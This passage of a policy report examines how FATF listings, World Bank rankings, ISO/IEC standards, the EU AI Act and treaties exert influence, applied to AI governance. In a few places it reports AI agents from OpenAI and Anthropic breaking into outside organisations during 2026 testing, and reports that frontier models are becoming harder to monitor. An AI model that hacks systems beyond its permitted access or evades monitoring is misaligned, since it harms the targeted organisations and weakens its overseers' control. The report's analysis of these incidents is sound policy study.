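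Morse tested the financial part of the argument using quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, which include foreign deposits and debts to foreign lenders. The statistical model compared quarters when a country was on a list with quarters when it was not, controlling for inflation, growth and other influences. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in these liabilities.

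Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the analysis and found that the model had dropped any observation with a missing value for one of the other influences. This cut the sample from 3,288 observations to 656 and left only 10 of the 47 listed countries. When they removed the other influences but kept the small sample, the fall in liabilities remained. They then added back the missing countries, for a total of 2,680 observations, and could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds, where they had thought investors might react faster.

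Their result undermines the claim that listing hurts most countries financially, but it doesn't rule out harm to some. Case-Ruchala and Nance acknowledge that the larger comparison leaves out inflation, growth and other factors, and they warn against reading it as causal. It also averages over very different economies. Listing might seriously harm a country that depends on foreign banks while having almost no effect on one that barely uses them. Morse found that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest.

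Lagarda and Verastegui tried to solve some of these problems with data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for, then compared the quarters around each listing with what they would have expected without the listing. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Using a second method, they looked for a sudden change at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less, and less consistently.

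Many banks update the country ratings in their compliance software only when FATF issues its official statement, but some react earlier, while the evaluation is still going on. A study that only compares flows before and after the announcement may therefore underestimate the effect. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite an earlier study of bank messages by Collin and colleagues, in which grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments.

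Given the newer evidence, some financial harm is fairly likely, especially in emerging economies that are open to trade and foreign capital, where Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest effects. This evidence covers only formal channels, so it would exclude money that moved to informal transfer services or cryptocurrencies. It also doesn't show that money laundering fell.

Leaving the grey list brought back only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This partial recovery gives countries more reason to avoid the list but less reason to reform once they are on it. If a country loses 10 points by being listed and reform recovers only 5, it will refuse a reform that sets it back 7, although it would have accepted the same loss to stay off the list.

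Governments may also comply with FATF because they expect financial harm, whether or not it would follow. Case-Ruchala and Nance note that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary, and suggest that these insiders may not have updated their beliefs as conditions changed. If so, FATF has more influence than banks' actual reactions would give it. It could lose some of that influence if several countries ignored the lists and suffered little harm.

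### How much power FATF borrows

If American and European regulators stopped fining banks for weak checks on their customers, banks could save a lot of money by dropping many of the checks, and being on the grey list would do a country much less harm. Most of M in FATF's case therefore seems to come from large financial markets and the governments that police them.

FATF probably adds something those governments would find hard to supply separately. If the United States published its own list, other governments might suspect it of settling scores. A bank in Singapore has more reason to trust a judgement that many countries reached using a common method. FATF also tells a listed country what it must do to get off the list, whereas a bank that merely distrusts the country may never explain why.

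This advantage depends on FATF appearing impartial. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy claims in *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* that member countries are politicising the lists. Morse points out that American laws on trusts and real estate help people hide money in the United States too. Yet a small country like Fiji, which may have little financial crime, has to adopt the same laws as everyone else. A realist would expect a club of rich countries to treat poorer ones like this.

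### Rankings as pressure

A published judgement can also work by embarrassing people. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studies the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how little time and money companies had to spend complying with their regulations. The Bank had no explicit mandate over these regulations, and governments disagreed about how far to loosen them.

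The Bank had collected such data for several years before it began ranking countries in the mid-2000s. A 2005 staff report explained the appeal of a single rank by saying that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The following year King Abdullah said he wanted Saudi Arabia to be in the top ten by 2010. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* records less ambitious targets set by other governments, with Indonesia aiming for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20.

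Doshi and colleagues found that reforms generally sped up once the Bank published the rankings. This could have had other causes, such as a fashion for deregulation, so they also ran an experiment. They varied what a panel of professional investors learned about countries' rankings, which changed how the investors judged opportunities in those countries. The experiment separates the effect of the ranking from that of the regulations, since only the information changed. But the investors were answering a survey, and might have checked more carefully before investing their own money.

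Doshi and colleagues found that Indian politicians expected the World Bank's ranking to affect investors, domestic politics and officials' reputations. Prime Minister Modi copied the Bank's approach within India to pressure local officials. An official whose department gets a bad score may lose standing even if no investor leaves, so rankings can work through R as well as M.

The World Bank's ranking also got some of its power from money. The Bank makes loans, and an American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, used some of the ranking's indicators to decide which countries to fund. Doshi and colleagues reply that the Bank could already apply financial pressure and would hardly have needed such an elaborate ranking to do so. This is a reasonable argument about the Bank's intentions, but a government might still have improved its rank partly to get aid.

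China led an attempt to remove the rankings from the World Bank's Doing Business report, which suggests it thought they had some effect. The Bank stopped publishing the report in 2021, after an outside investigation reported that staff had improperly altered data for China and several other countries. A body whose influence depends on its scores therefore needs to protect the people who calculate them from pressure by its most powerful members.

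### Safety ratings, procurement and insurance in AI

AI developers also receive public grades, from the Future of Life Institute, but buyers have much less reason to act on them than banks have to act on FATF's list. A bank that ignores the list may be fined. A law firm that buys a model from a badly graded developer usually risks nothing, and if the developer later loses control of a more dangerous model, most of the harm will fall on other people.

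A company that wants one of the most capable models also has only a handful of developers to choose from, whereas a bank can do without customers in several grey-listed countries. If those developers all get poor grades for the same reason, the company can't punish one by switching to another.

Governments could give the grades more weight by copying what they did with banks. A health regulator, for instance, could require any hospital that chose a badly graded developer to explain why in writing, and fine it if it didn't. Hospitals would then ask developers for better safeguards. An international body could produce the grades, but its power would come from the regulator.

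Procurement works more directly because the government is the customer. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it punished the company for keeping to a restriction rather than breaking one. Governments can therefore use procurement to enforce whichever norms they prefer, and an international body would first have to persuade them to prefer its own.

An insurer might be a more neutral judge, because it loses money when things go wrong. In a hypothetical example, an insurer charges a developer 40 million dollars a year but would charge only 10 million if outside evaluators confirmed certain safeguards. If the safeguards cost 20 million a year, the developer saves 10 million a year by adopting them. The insurer could offer this discount without a government order, but it would need evaluators it can trust, and an international body could certify them.

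Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but they have few such records for the most capable AI systems. They also cap payouts, so the price of a policy that covers losses up to 1 billion dollars does not reflect the difference between an accident that costs 1 billion and one that costs 100 billion. And a wealthy developer could go without insurance unless the law or its customers required it.

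Losing access to chips or cloud computing would hurt a developer more than a bad grade, because it could not train or run its models without them. An international body that relied on chip controls would clearly be borrowing American power, since the United States has tightened or relaxed them for its own reasons, not because such a body found that someone had broken a rule. Cloud companies could act on their own by refusing service to a developer that broke a safety promise. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in leading developers and would lose money by punishing those developers, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres.

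### Customers and investors after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of July 2026 gave customers and investors a reason to punish developers, but the available figures show no sign that they did. In mid-August, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than 40 billion dollars a year. By 29 September the figure was close to 70 billion, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the number.

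The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, so the rise between them is uncertain. Even if the rise is real, revenue might have grown faster without the hack. OpenAI also began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and customers who wanted it may have cared more about what it could do than about the July incident.

Anthropic's figures are even weaker evidence of how customers reacted. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single source for revenue up to the end of July. Anthropic disclosed only on 30 July that its own models had broken into outside organisations, so customers barely had time to respond before the period ended.

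The hack does not seem to have deterred investors either. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion, up from 852 billion in March. Investors may not accept that valuation, so a completed deal would be better evidence. They might also have read the hack as proof of how capable OpenAI's agents were, which could even have raised the valuation.

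If these figures are roughly right, M was close to zero for OpenAI, as in the third row of the table. Contract records would test this better than total revenue. Researchers could compare how many business customers renewed with OpenAI after July and how many renewed with a developer that had reported no such incident. Hospitals and banks would be especially informative, because they have the most to lose if an AI agent breaks into their systems.

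## How standards bodies make voluntary rules hard to refuse

A technical standard is a written specification that sets out, for example, the dimensions of a bank card or how to build a gas stove so that heat doesn't cause a leak. Such standards can put pressure on a company even when its customers care little about safety. Businesses apparently kept buying from OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face, but few would buy software that couldn't exchange data with their other systems.

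In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) illustrate the need for standards with a fire that destroyed much of historic Baltimore. Crews came from as far away as New York, but most could only watch because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

No one has to follow a technical standard unless a law or contract requires it. Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce about 80 per cent of international product standards. In 2017 they set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. By August 2024 it had published 31 standards and was working on 36 more, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024).

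### From proposal to published standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. In most rich countries these are private organisations too. ISO describes the stages that a text passes through:

| Stage | Who decides | What the text needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies taking part in the committee, in a three-month vote | A simple majority, with at least five members supplying experts |
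| Working draft | A group of experts, who do not represent their countries | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee draft | National bodies taking part in the committee | Consensus, after as many drafts as necessary |
| Draft standard | All full ISO members, in a three-month vote | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All ISO members, in a two-month vote | The same as for the draft standard |

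Suppose 60 countries vote on a draft, including the 30 that take part in the committee. The draft passes if at least 20 of those 30 vote yes and no more than 15 of the 60 vote no. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can block a standard alone. ISO's secretariat then publishes the approved text, usually for a fee.

Microsoft dominated the market for office software, but it still needed votes from national bodies to make its document format, Office Open XML, an ISO and IEC standard. Members rejected the format in September 2007. After a meeting to deal with objections, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. The format then passed, with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against, according to Quality Digest.

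These committees reach consensus when no member maintains an objection for which it has given technical reasons. A delegate who objects only that a clause would hurt companies at home can therefore lose the argument. Committees also can't reopen a finished stage unless members reject the draft, so those who join early settle most of the scope. Companies usually pay for their own experts to attend, which favours firms from rich countries.

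The procedure is slow for AI. Its three fixed-length votes take eight months in total, not counting drafting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument that government AI safety institutes could write standards faster, though people may consider them less legitimate.

### How laws, trade rules and auditors use the text

Governments often copy or cite a standard when they write a regulation, and trade law encourages them to choose an international one. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished. A member can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security.

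Suppose Brazil wants to require AI medical devices to log their decisions, and ISO already has a standard for such logs. If Brazil adopts the standard for safety reasons, a country that complains has to prove that the rule is an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If Brazil writes a different rule that could significantly affect trade, it has to notify other WTO members, show them the draft on request and consider their comments. Brazil can also choose to have no rule on logs.

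Such trade rules are meant to prevent behaviour like Japan's in 1986, when a Japanese safety body adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli recount that Japan withdrew the standard after the United States and European governments began a formal trade complaint, but by then the season was nearly over.

The WTO agreement covers products, and da Fonseca Azevedo notes that it is unsettled whether AI fits its terms. A medical scanner containing AI is clearly a product, but a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers looks more like a service. The agreement also excludes the specifications governments set for their own purchases. A government that loses a dispute has had less to fear since December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing new cases for lack of judges.

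Contracts and liability put more direct pressure on companies to follow voluntary standards. A shop may be liable if it sells a gas stove without a common safety feature, even though most buyers have never read the standard. The shop therefore asks the manufacturer for proof that the stove complies, and the manufacturer pays an auditor to provide it. A bank buying an AI system may ask for similar proof to protect itself. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, says that standards give companies credibility and access to markets, and make them "more bankable".

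These links can also keep competitors out. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for common technical protocols in AI governance, warns that established companies can capture a standard or tie it to their own tools. A small developer may then be unable to afford compliance. The paper also points out that without common standards, one country may classify a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, so the developer has to pay for two assessments.

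### Why a settled standard needs no police

Suppose a large American company and a small French one both sell AI agents that book travel and pay invoices. Each agent has to prove which company is responsible for it, and each company has designed its own digital credential for this. Each cell shows the points the companies earn per month, with the American company first.

| | French company uses American format | French company uses French format |
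|---|---|---|
| **American company uses American format** | 10, 6 | 5, 1 |
| **American company uses French format** | 3, 0 | 7, 9 |

If both companies use the American format, the French company would fall from 6 points to 1 by returning to its own, and the American company would fall from 10 to 3 by switching. If both use the French format, each would also lose points by leaving it. So once the companies have settled on either format, they keep using it even if no one inspects or fines them.

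In the earlier inequality, the gain from breaking the rule is negative here, so the companies comply even if there is no chance of detection and no outside penalty.

Something similar happened with the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about six months. No law required them to support a competitor's format, but they presumably wanted their models to work with the connections that programmers were already building.

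A settled standard can also persist after a better one becomes available. If a new credential would earn each company one more point a month, but only if both adopted it, neither will want to switch alone. Electrical plugs have the same problem. Büthe and Mattli note that countries with the same voltage still use different plugs, some less safe than others, because a change would require hundreds of millions of adapters. A standards committee can help by arranging for everyone to switch at once.

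### Who decides which standard wins

The table also shows how the stronger company can get its way. While the two companies disagree, the American one earns 5 points a month and the French one earns 1. Accepting the other's format would raise the American company's earnings by 2 and the French company's by 5, so the French company is likely to give in first. A year later, an observer would see two companies freely following the same standard and could easily miss how size had influenced the choice.

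Krasner made this argument about states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He thought research on regimes had paid too much attention to deals that states fail to reach. In communications, states mostly disagreed about which of several beneficial deals to choose. These deals lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where one side can do better only if another does worse. The two shared-format outcomes in the table are both on this frontier. Krasner concluded that the states' relative power explained which deal they reached.

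His cases also show when states agree on rules. States formed no regime for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites) because power was lopsided and they did not share basic principles. No state could settle matters alone for the radio spectrum or telecommunications, so states created regimes for both and changed the rules as power shifted.

Büthe and Mattli disagree with Krasner about standards bodies. By most realist measures, the United States and Europe had similar economic and political resources, so their companies should have done about equally well. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards experts at companies in the United States and four European countries, in five industries from chemicals to medical devices, and received 1,385 responses. Of the European respondents, 93 per cent thought that standards should come first and foremost from international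 bodies, compared with 52 per cent of the Americans.

They attribute the difference to how each side organises standards at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, structured much like ISO. The United States has several hundred organisations that write standards, compete for members and treat news of international drafts as something to sell. As a result, American companies hear about drafts later. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which companies can influence the content, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a new standard that affected them, compared with less than 70 per cent of American firms. American firms also reported more often that the first proposals differed from their current practice.

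Two-thirds of American companies said they rarely asked the Commerce Department for help, and they asked it less often than European companies asked their own governments. This suggests that governments were not directing the process behind the scenes.

Their 2011 book, *New Global Rulers*, adds a comparison with accounting. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) summarises the book's finding that American interests usually win in the private body that sets international accounting standards, because American institutions are well organised in finance. The United States had the same overall power in both fields, so overall power can't explain why it won in finance and lost in manufacturing. A realist could still answer that power in finance differs from power in manufacturing.

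The survey relies on companies' own reports, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of the standards themselves. It also included no software companies and no Chinese companies. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has since greatly increased its participation and leadership in ISO and the IEC. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation based on a new database, finds that political and strategic factors drive standardization at ISO alongside economic ones.

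China is also active in AI standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security standards, said of his friends in China, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". This fits Büthe and Mattli's explanation, though a realist would reply that China could afford to send so many experts only after it became rich.

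Poorer countries also take part. According to Biometric Update, countries that borrow from the World Bank supplied 29 of the 42 national delegations at the study group's plenary in June 2026. They can help decide how an AI agent proves its identity, but not whether OpenAI trains its next model.

### Why a limit on training is different

Suppose governments wanted developers to stay below a certain amount of computation when training a model. A standards committee could decide how to count it, including whether to count failed runs or the computation used to generate training data. Everyone would gain from using the same method, since otherwise nobody could compare how much computation two models took to train.

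The training limit itself is a collaboration problem, like the drought rule. The French company in the table above loses 5 points a month by leaving the shared credential, but a developer that exceeds a training limit may gain customers, because its model still works with everyone else's software and is probably more capable. The violation may also be hard to detect. People notice that a hose doesn't fit a hydrant at the first fire, but an oversized training run may look like any other work in a data centre.

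Krasner's remote sensing case is the closer comparison. A state with satellites could observe other countries without their cooperation, much as a company can train a model in Texas without Kenya's. Writing the limit on training computation into an ISO standard wouldn't change this, because someone would still have to measure the computation and penalise developers that used too much.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

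ISO and the IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. An auditor checks, for instance, whether the organisation has an AI policy, has assessed the risks of its systems and has put someone in charge of managing those risks. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and looks for records showing that people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

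Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited auditor had certified it. Amazon and Microsoft have obtained certificates for particular services, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. A certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope, so a company can have one for an office assistant without an auditor examining how it trains its largest models.

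Büthe and Mattli separate product standards, which describe what a company sells, from management standards such as the ISO 9000 series, which describe how the company works. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. Suppose one developer refuses to release a model that helps with a dangerous biological task in more than 1 per cent of attempts, and another accepts up to 20 per cent. Both could be certified if they had assessed the risk, recorded their reasons and followed their own procedures. A customer could not tell from the certificate which model was safer.

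Biometric Update attributes the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models to a configuration error that gave the models internet access. Anthropic had received its certificate more than a year earlier, so customers shouldn't take the certificate as evidence that a model will stay within its limits. The standard may still be useful, since nobody knows how many errors its routines prevented.

A product standard for frontier models would be more informative. For example, it could require that a model fail a fixed set of hacking tasks under fixed conditions. Evaluators would first have to agree on how to run such tests, and the network of AI institutes has only begun that work. Developers might also train their models to meet the requirements of a published test without making them safer.

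### The European route from standard to law

The EU's AI Act links standards to law unusually closely. The European Commission asks two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though authorities can still try to show that it doesn't. The quality-management standard EN 18286 is meant to offer this presumption of conformity.

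A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. Suppose following the standard costs 200,000 euros, while the company's own method costs 120,000 plus 150,000 for the lawyers and tests needed to justify it. The company saves 70,000 euros by choosing the standard, even though it is legally voluntary. In a March 2024 case about public access to toy standards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these harmonised standards form part of EU law.

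The standards bodies have also had some influence on when the law applies, although they could not vote on it. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, and the committees missed that deadline. Legislators later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit decisions, partly because the standards were not ready and partly because of pressure from industry. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, 2 August 2028.

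The rules for high-risk systems cover particular uses of AI. General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude fall under separate rules, for which the Commission has relied on a code of practice that independent experts finished in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

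Meta still has to comply with the law after refusing to sign the code, but it must find its own way to demonstrate compliance, whereas signatories have an agreed one. Its refusal suggests that a large company can reject a voluntary text if it is willing to argue with the regulator. xAI's choice is more surprising, because it accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties for frontier models but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

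Over 180 organisations signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. The comparison is weak evidence of which rules companies prefer, because far more companies produce such content than train general-purpose models.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 40 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.2 billion.

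The Commission can also bar AI models from the EU market. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the same developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market would cost it 8 billion euros a year, far more than the largest fine.

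So far the Commission has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data.

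In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules.

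Three civil-society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, then urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Until the EU can check them, a false claim may go unnoticed unless an employee or a competitor exposes it.

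A recall also cannot affect a model that isn't on sale. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but it would first have to know that the model existed and get access to it. The prospect of losing European sales later may still make developers more careful.

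The US government could discourage the Commission from using its powers. After the EU announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of robbing American companies and threatened "a very big price". If the Commission avoided fining an American developer because of such threats, realists could fairly count that as evidence for their account.

### American state laws that cite standards

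Some US states have put international standards into law without an EU-style presumption. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

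SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they use standards, but it doesn't say which standards to use or how fully to follow them. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement by briefly explaining why it found most of them unsuitable. But the law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Anthropic wrote a particular ISO test into its framework and then skipped the test, it could be breaking California law, even though ISO has no authority in California.

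Colorado went further by naming ISO/IEC 42001 in the AI law it passed in 2024. As passed, the law let companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, rely on the standard when designing the required risk-management programme. The legislature later postponed the law. Like the EU, Colorado offered companies a familiar way to comply, but it accepted an existing standard instead of ordering a new one.

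### How much influence would survive without the EU market

The results of the backer test differ between standards. If the EU repealed the AI Act, a shared credential for AI agents would survive, because each company would still want its agents to work with the others'. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably keep many of its users too. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft obtained certificates before the Commission could fine anyone over a general-purpose model, and business customers would keep asking for them. EN 18286 would lose its main attraction, which is a presumption of conformity with the Act.

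The code of practice would lose most of its force as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed and might keep them, but they would no longer have to answer the AI Office's questions. Biometric Update notes that standards can't determine who must comply, who inspects or what penalties follow. In Europe, legislators, the Commission and national authorities make those decisions.

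The EU would still find it hard to replace what the standards bodies contribute. Their committees choose the content of standards, and a company can influence it only by sending experts who make technical arguments. A text that many countries have voted on is also easier for Brazil or India to adopt than one written by the EU, and the WTO agreement gives them a reason to prefer it. Büthe and Mattli observe that American firms had to follow international standards to keep selling in fast-growing markets like these. ISO therefore gets its power from many markets, and it could lose any one of them, even the largest, more easily than CEN and CENELEC could lose the EU.

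The postponed rules for high-risk systems offer a chance to test whether a standard has influence without a law behind it. Until December 2027, providers of hiring software can use the European quality-management standard, but the legal duty it is meant to help them meet does not apply. Many may adopt it early to prepare, so widespread use would be little evidence that the standard has influence of its own. If hardly anyone used it before the deadline approached, that would be fairly strong evidence that its influence came from the law.

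## What earlier treaties achieved with and without inspection

Unlike a technical standard, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, so researchers have a long record for judging whether this legal force changes what states do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combines the statistical research on the question. The lead author writes on the Democracy Without Borders website that the project took ten years and that the team sorted through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

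One research team concluded that treaties had mostly failed to do what their makers intended, except in trade and finance. *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a briefing from the team's own research centre, Global Strategy Lab, reports no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. An AI safety agreement would probably be more like these treaties than like a trade treaty.

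The study's title slightly overstates its evidence. The briefing acknowledges that researchers may not have studied many of these treaties rigorously enough to detect an effect. Because the studies measured very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This score shows how clearly a study detected an effect, not how much good the treaty did. A hypothetical treaty that cut pollution by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 would score 4, while one that cut it by 20 per cent with a standard error of 10 would score only 2.

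Hoffman and colleagues found that including an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that might make the weaker kinds of treaty work better. A later commentary, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, reports that they also found that successful treaties work through socialization and norms rather than long-term legal mechanisms. Socialization here means that officials who deal regularly with foreign colleagues come to regard certain conduct as normal.

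Realists and institutionalists can both cite these findings. Realists can point out that most treaties had no measurable effect and that enforcement depends on someone strong. Institutionalists can answer that trade and finance treaties did work, with help from norms. The word "enforcement" doesn't settle the matter, because the review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties. Governments don't need an army to shame each other, but they do need a shared norm.

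### Whether treaties change states or select them

States, like the companies that made voluntary promises, may agree only to do what they already do. If only landlocked countries joined a ban on ocean fishing, every member would comply, but the treaty would not reduce fishing. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

Political scientists have examined this problem closely in a dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A member that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports and other current transactions. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting or punish them for refusing, and a state cannot formally take its acceptance back. Article VIII is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a promise by itself changes what a state does.

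Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that public legal promises influence what governments do, because breaking them damages a government's reputation. The data covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the obligations in Article VIII of the IMF agreement restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. After controlling for measurable differences such as economic growth and currency reserves, Simmons estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

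Von Stein (2005) used the same data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* and found that much of the change came before countries accepted Article VIII. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, beginning about four years before acceptance. The IMF encouraged this order by usually urging members to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

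Some reasons why a country might both accept and comply, such as a new finance minister's belief in open markets, don't appear in any dataset. To allow for them, von Stein estimated three equations together. One predicted which countries would accept, and the other two predicted restrictions, one for countries that had accepted and one for those that had not. Among countries that had accepted, the unexplained parts of the acceptance and restriction equations had a correlation of −0.53, which means the unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to accept also made it less likely to restrict payments.

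With this adjustment, acceptance made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year on. The study concluded that Article VIII mostly acts as a screen. Qualifying takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply, so investors can still learn something useful about a country from its acceptance.

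Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may lift its restrictions early because it plans to accept the obligation, so the treaty would have caused some of the change before acceptance. But von Stein had noted that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after acceptance, which is odd if governments were trying to protect their reputations.

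Simmons and Hopkins also found that the model included a variable that almost perfectly predicted whether a country had accepted, which makes estimates of this kind unreliable. When they reran the model assuming that no unmeasured factors were involved, the estimated effect for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from about 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between the two original estimates therefore came from other choices, such as how each model accounted for the passage of time.

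Simmons and Hopkins themselves compared similar countries. They took 66 countries in the six years around acceptance and searched 1,634 other six-year periods for countries that had looked the same beforehand, including in their past restrictions and openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after acceptance, the countries that had accepted were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Simmons and Hopkins also acknowledge that matching can't correct for unmeasured differences.

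In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the data with a model that allows for unmeasured factors but makes weaker assumptions about how they behave. They concluded that both sides were partly right. Among the countries that accepted, acceptance made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely on average, and the effect lasted about a decade. The model predicted that acceptance would have had a 10.5-point effect in the countries that stayed out, which suggests that those countries had the most to change.

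The promise probably had a modest effect of its own, even without fines. But importers and foreign suppliers notice when a government blocks their payments. Outsiders are less likely to notice a broken promise about what happens inside a data centre, so breaking it puts a government's reputation at much less risk.

### Easy treaties and demanding ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) had already raised the problem of selection for treaties in general. Their paper, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered a group of scholars that included Abram and Antonia Chayes. The Chayeses had argued in 1993 that states keep most of their treaties, and that breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, or events outside a government's control. On this view, punishment is mostly irrelevant, and it is more useful to settle disputes about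 the text, help struggling states comply and make everyone's conduct easier to see. The Chayeses thought that a government gains less from cheating when it expects others to find out, even if no sanctions follow.

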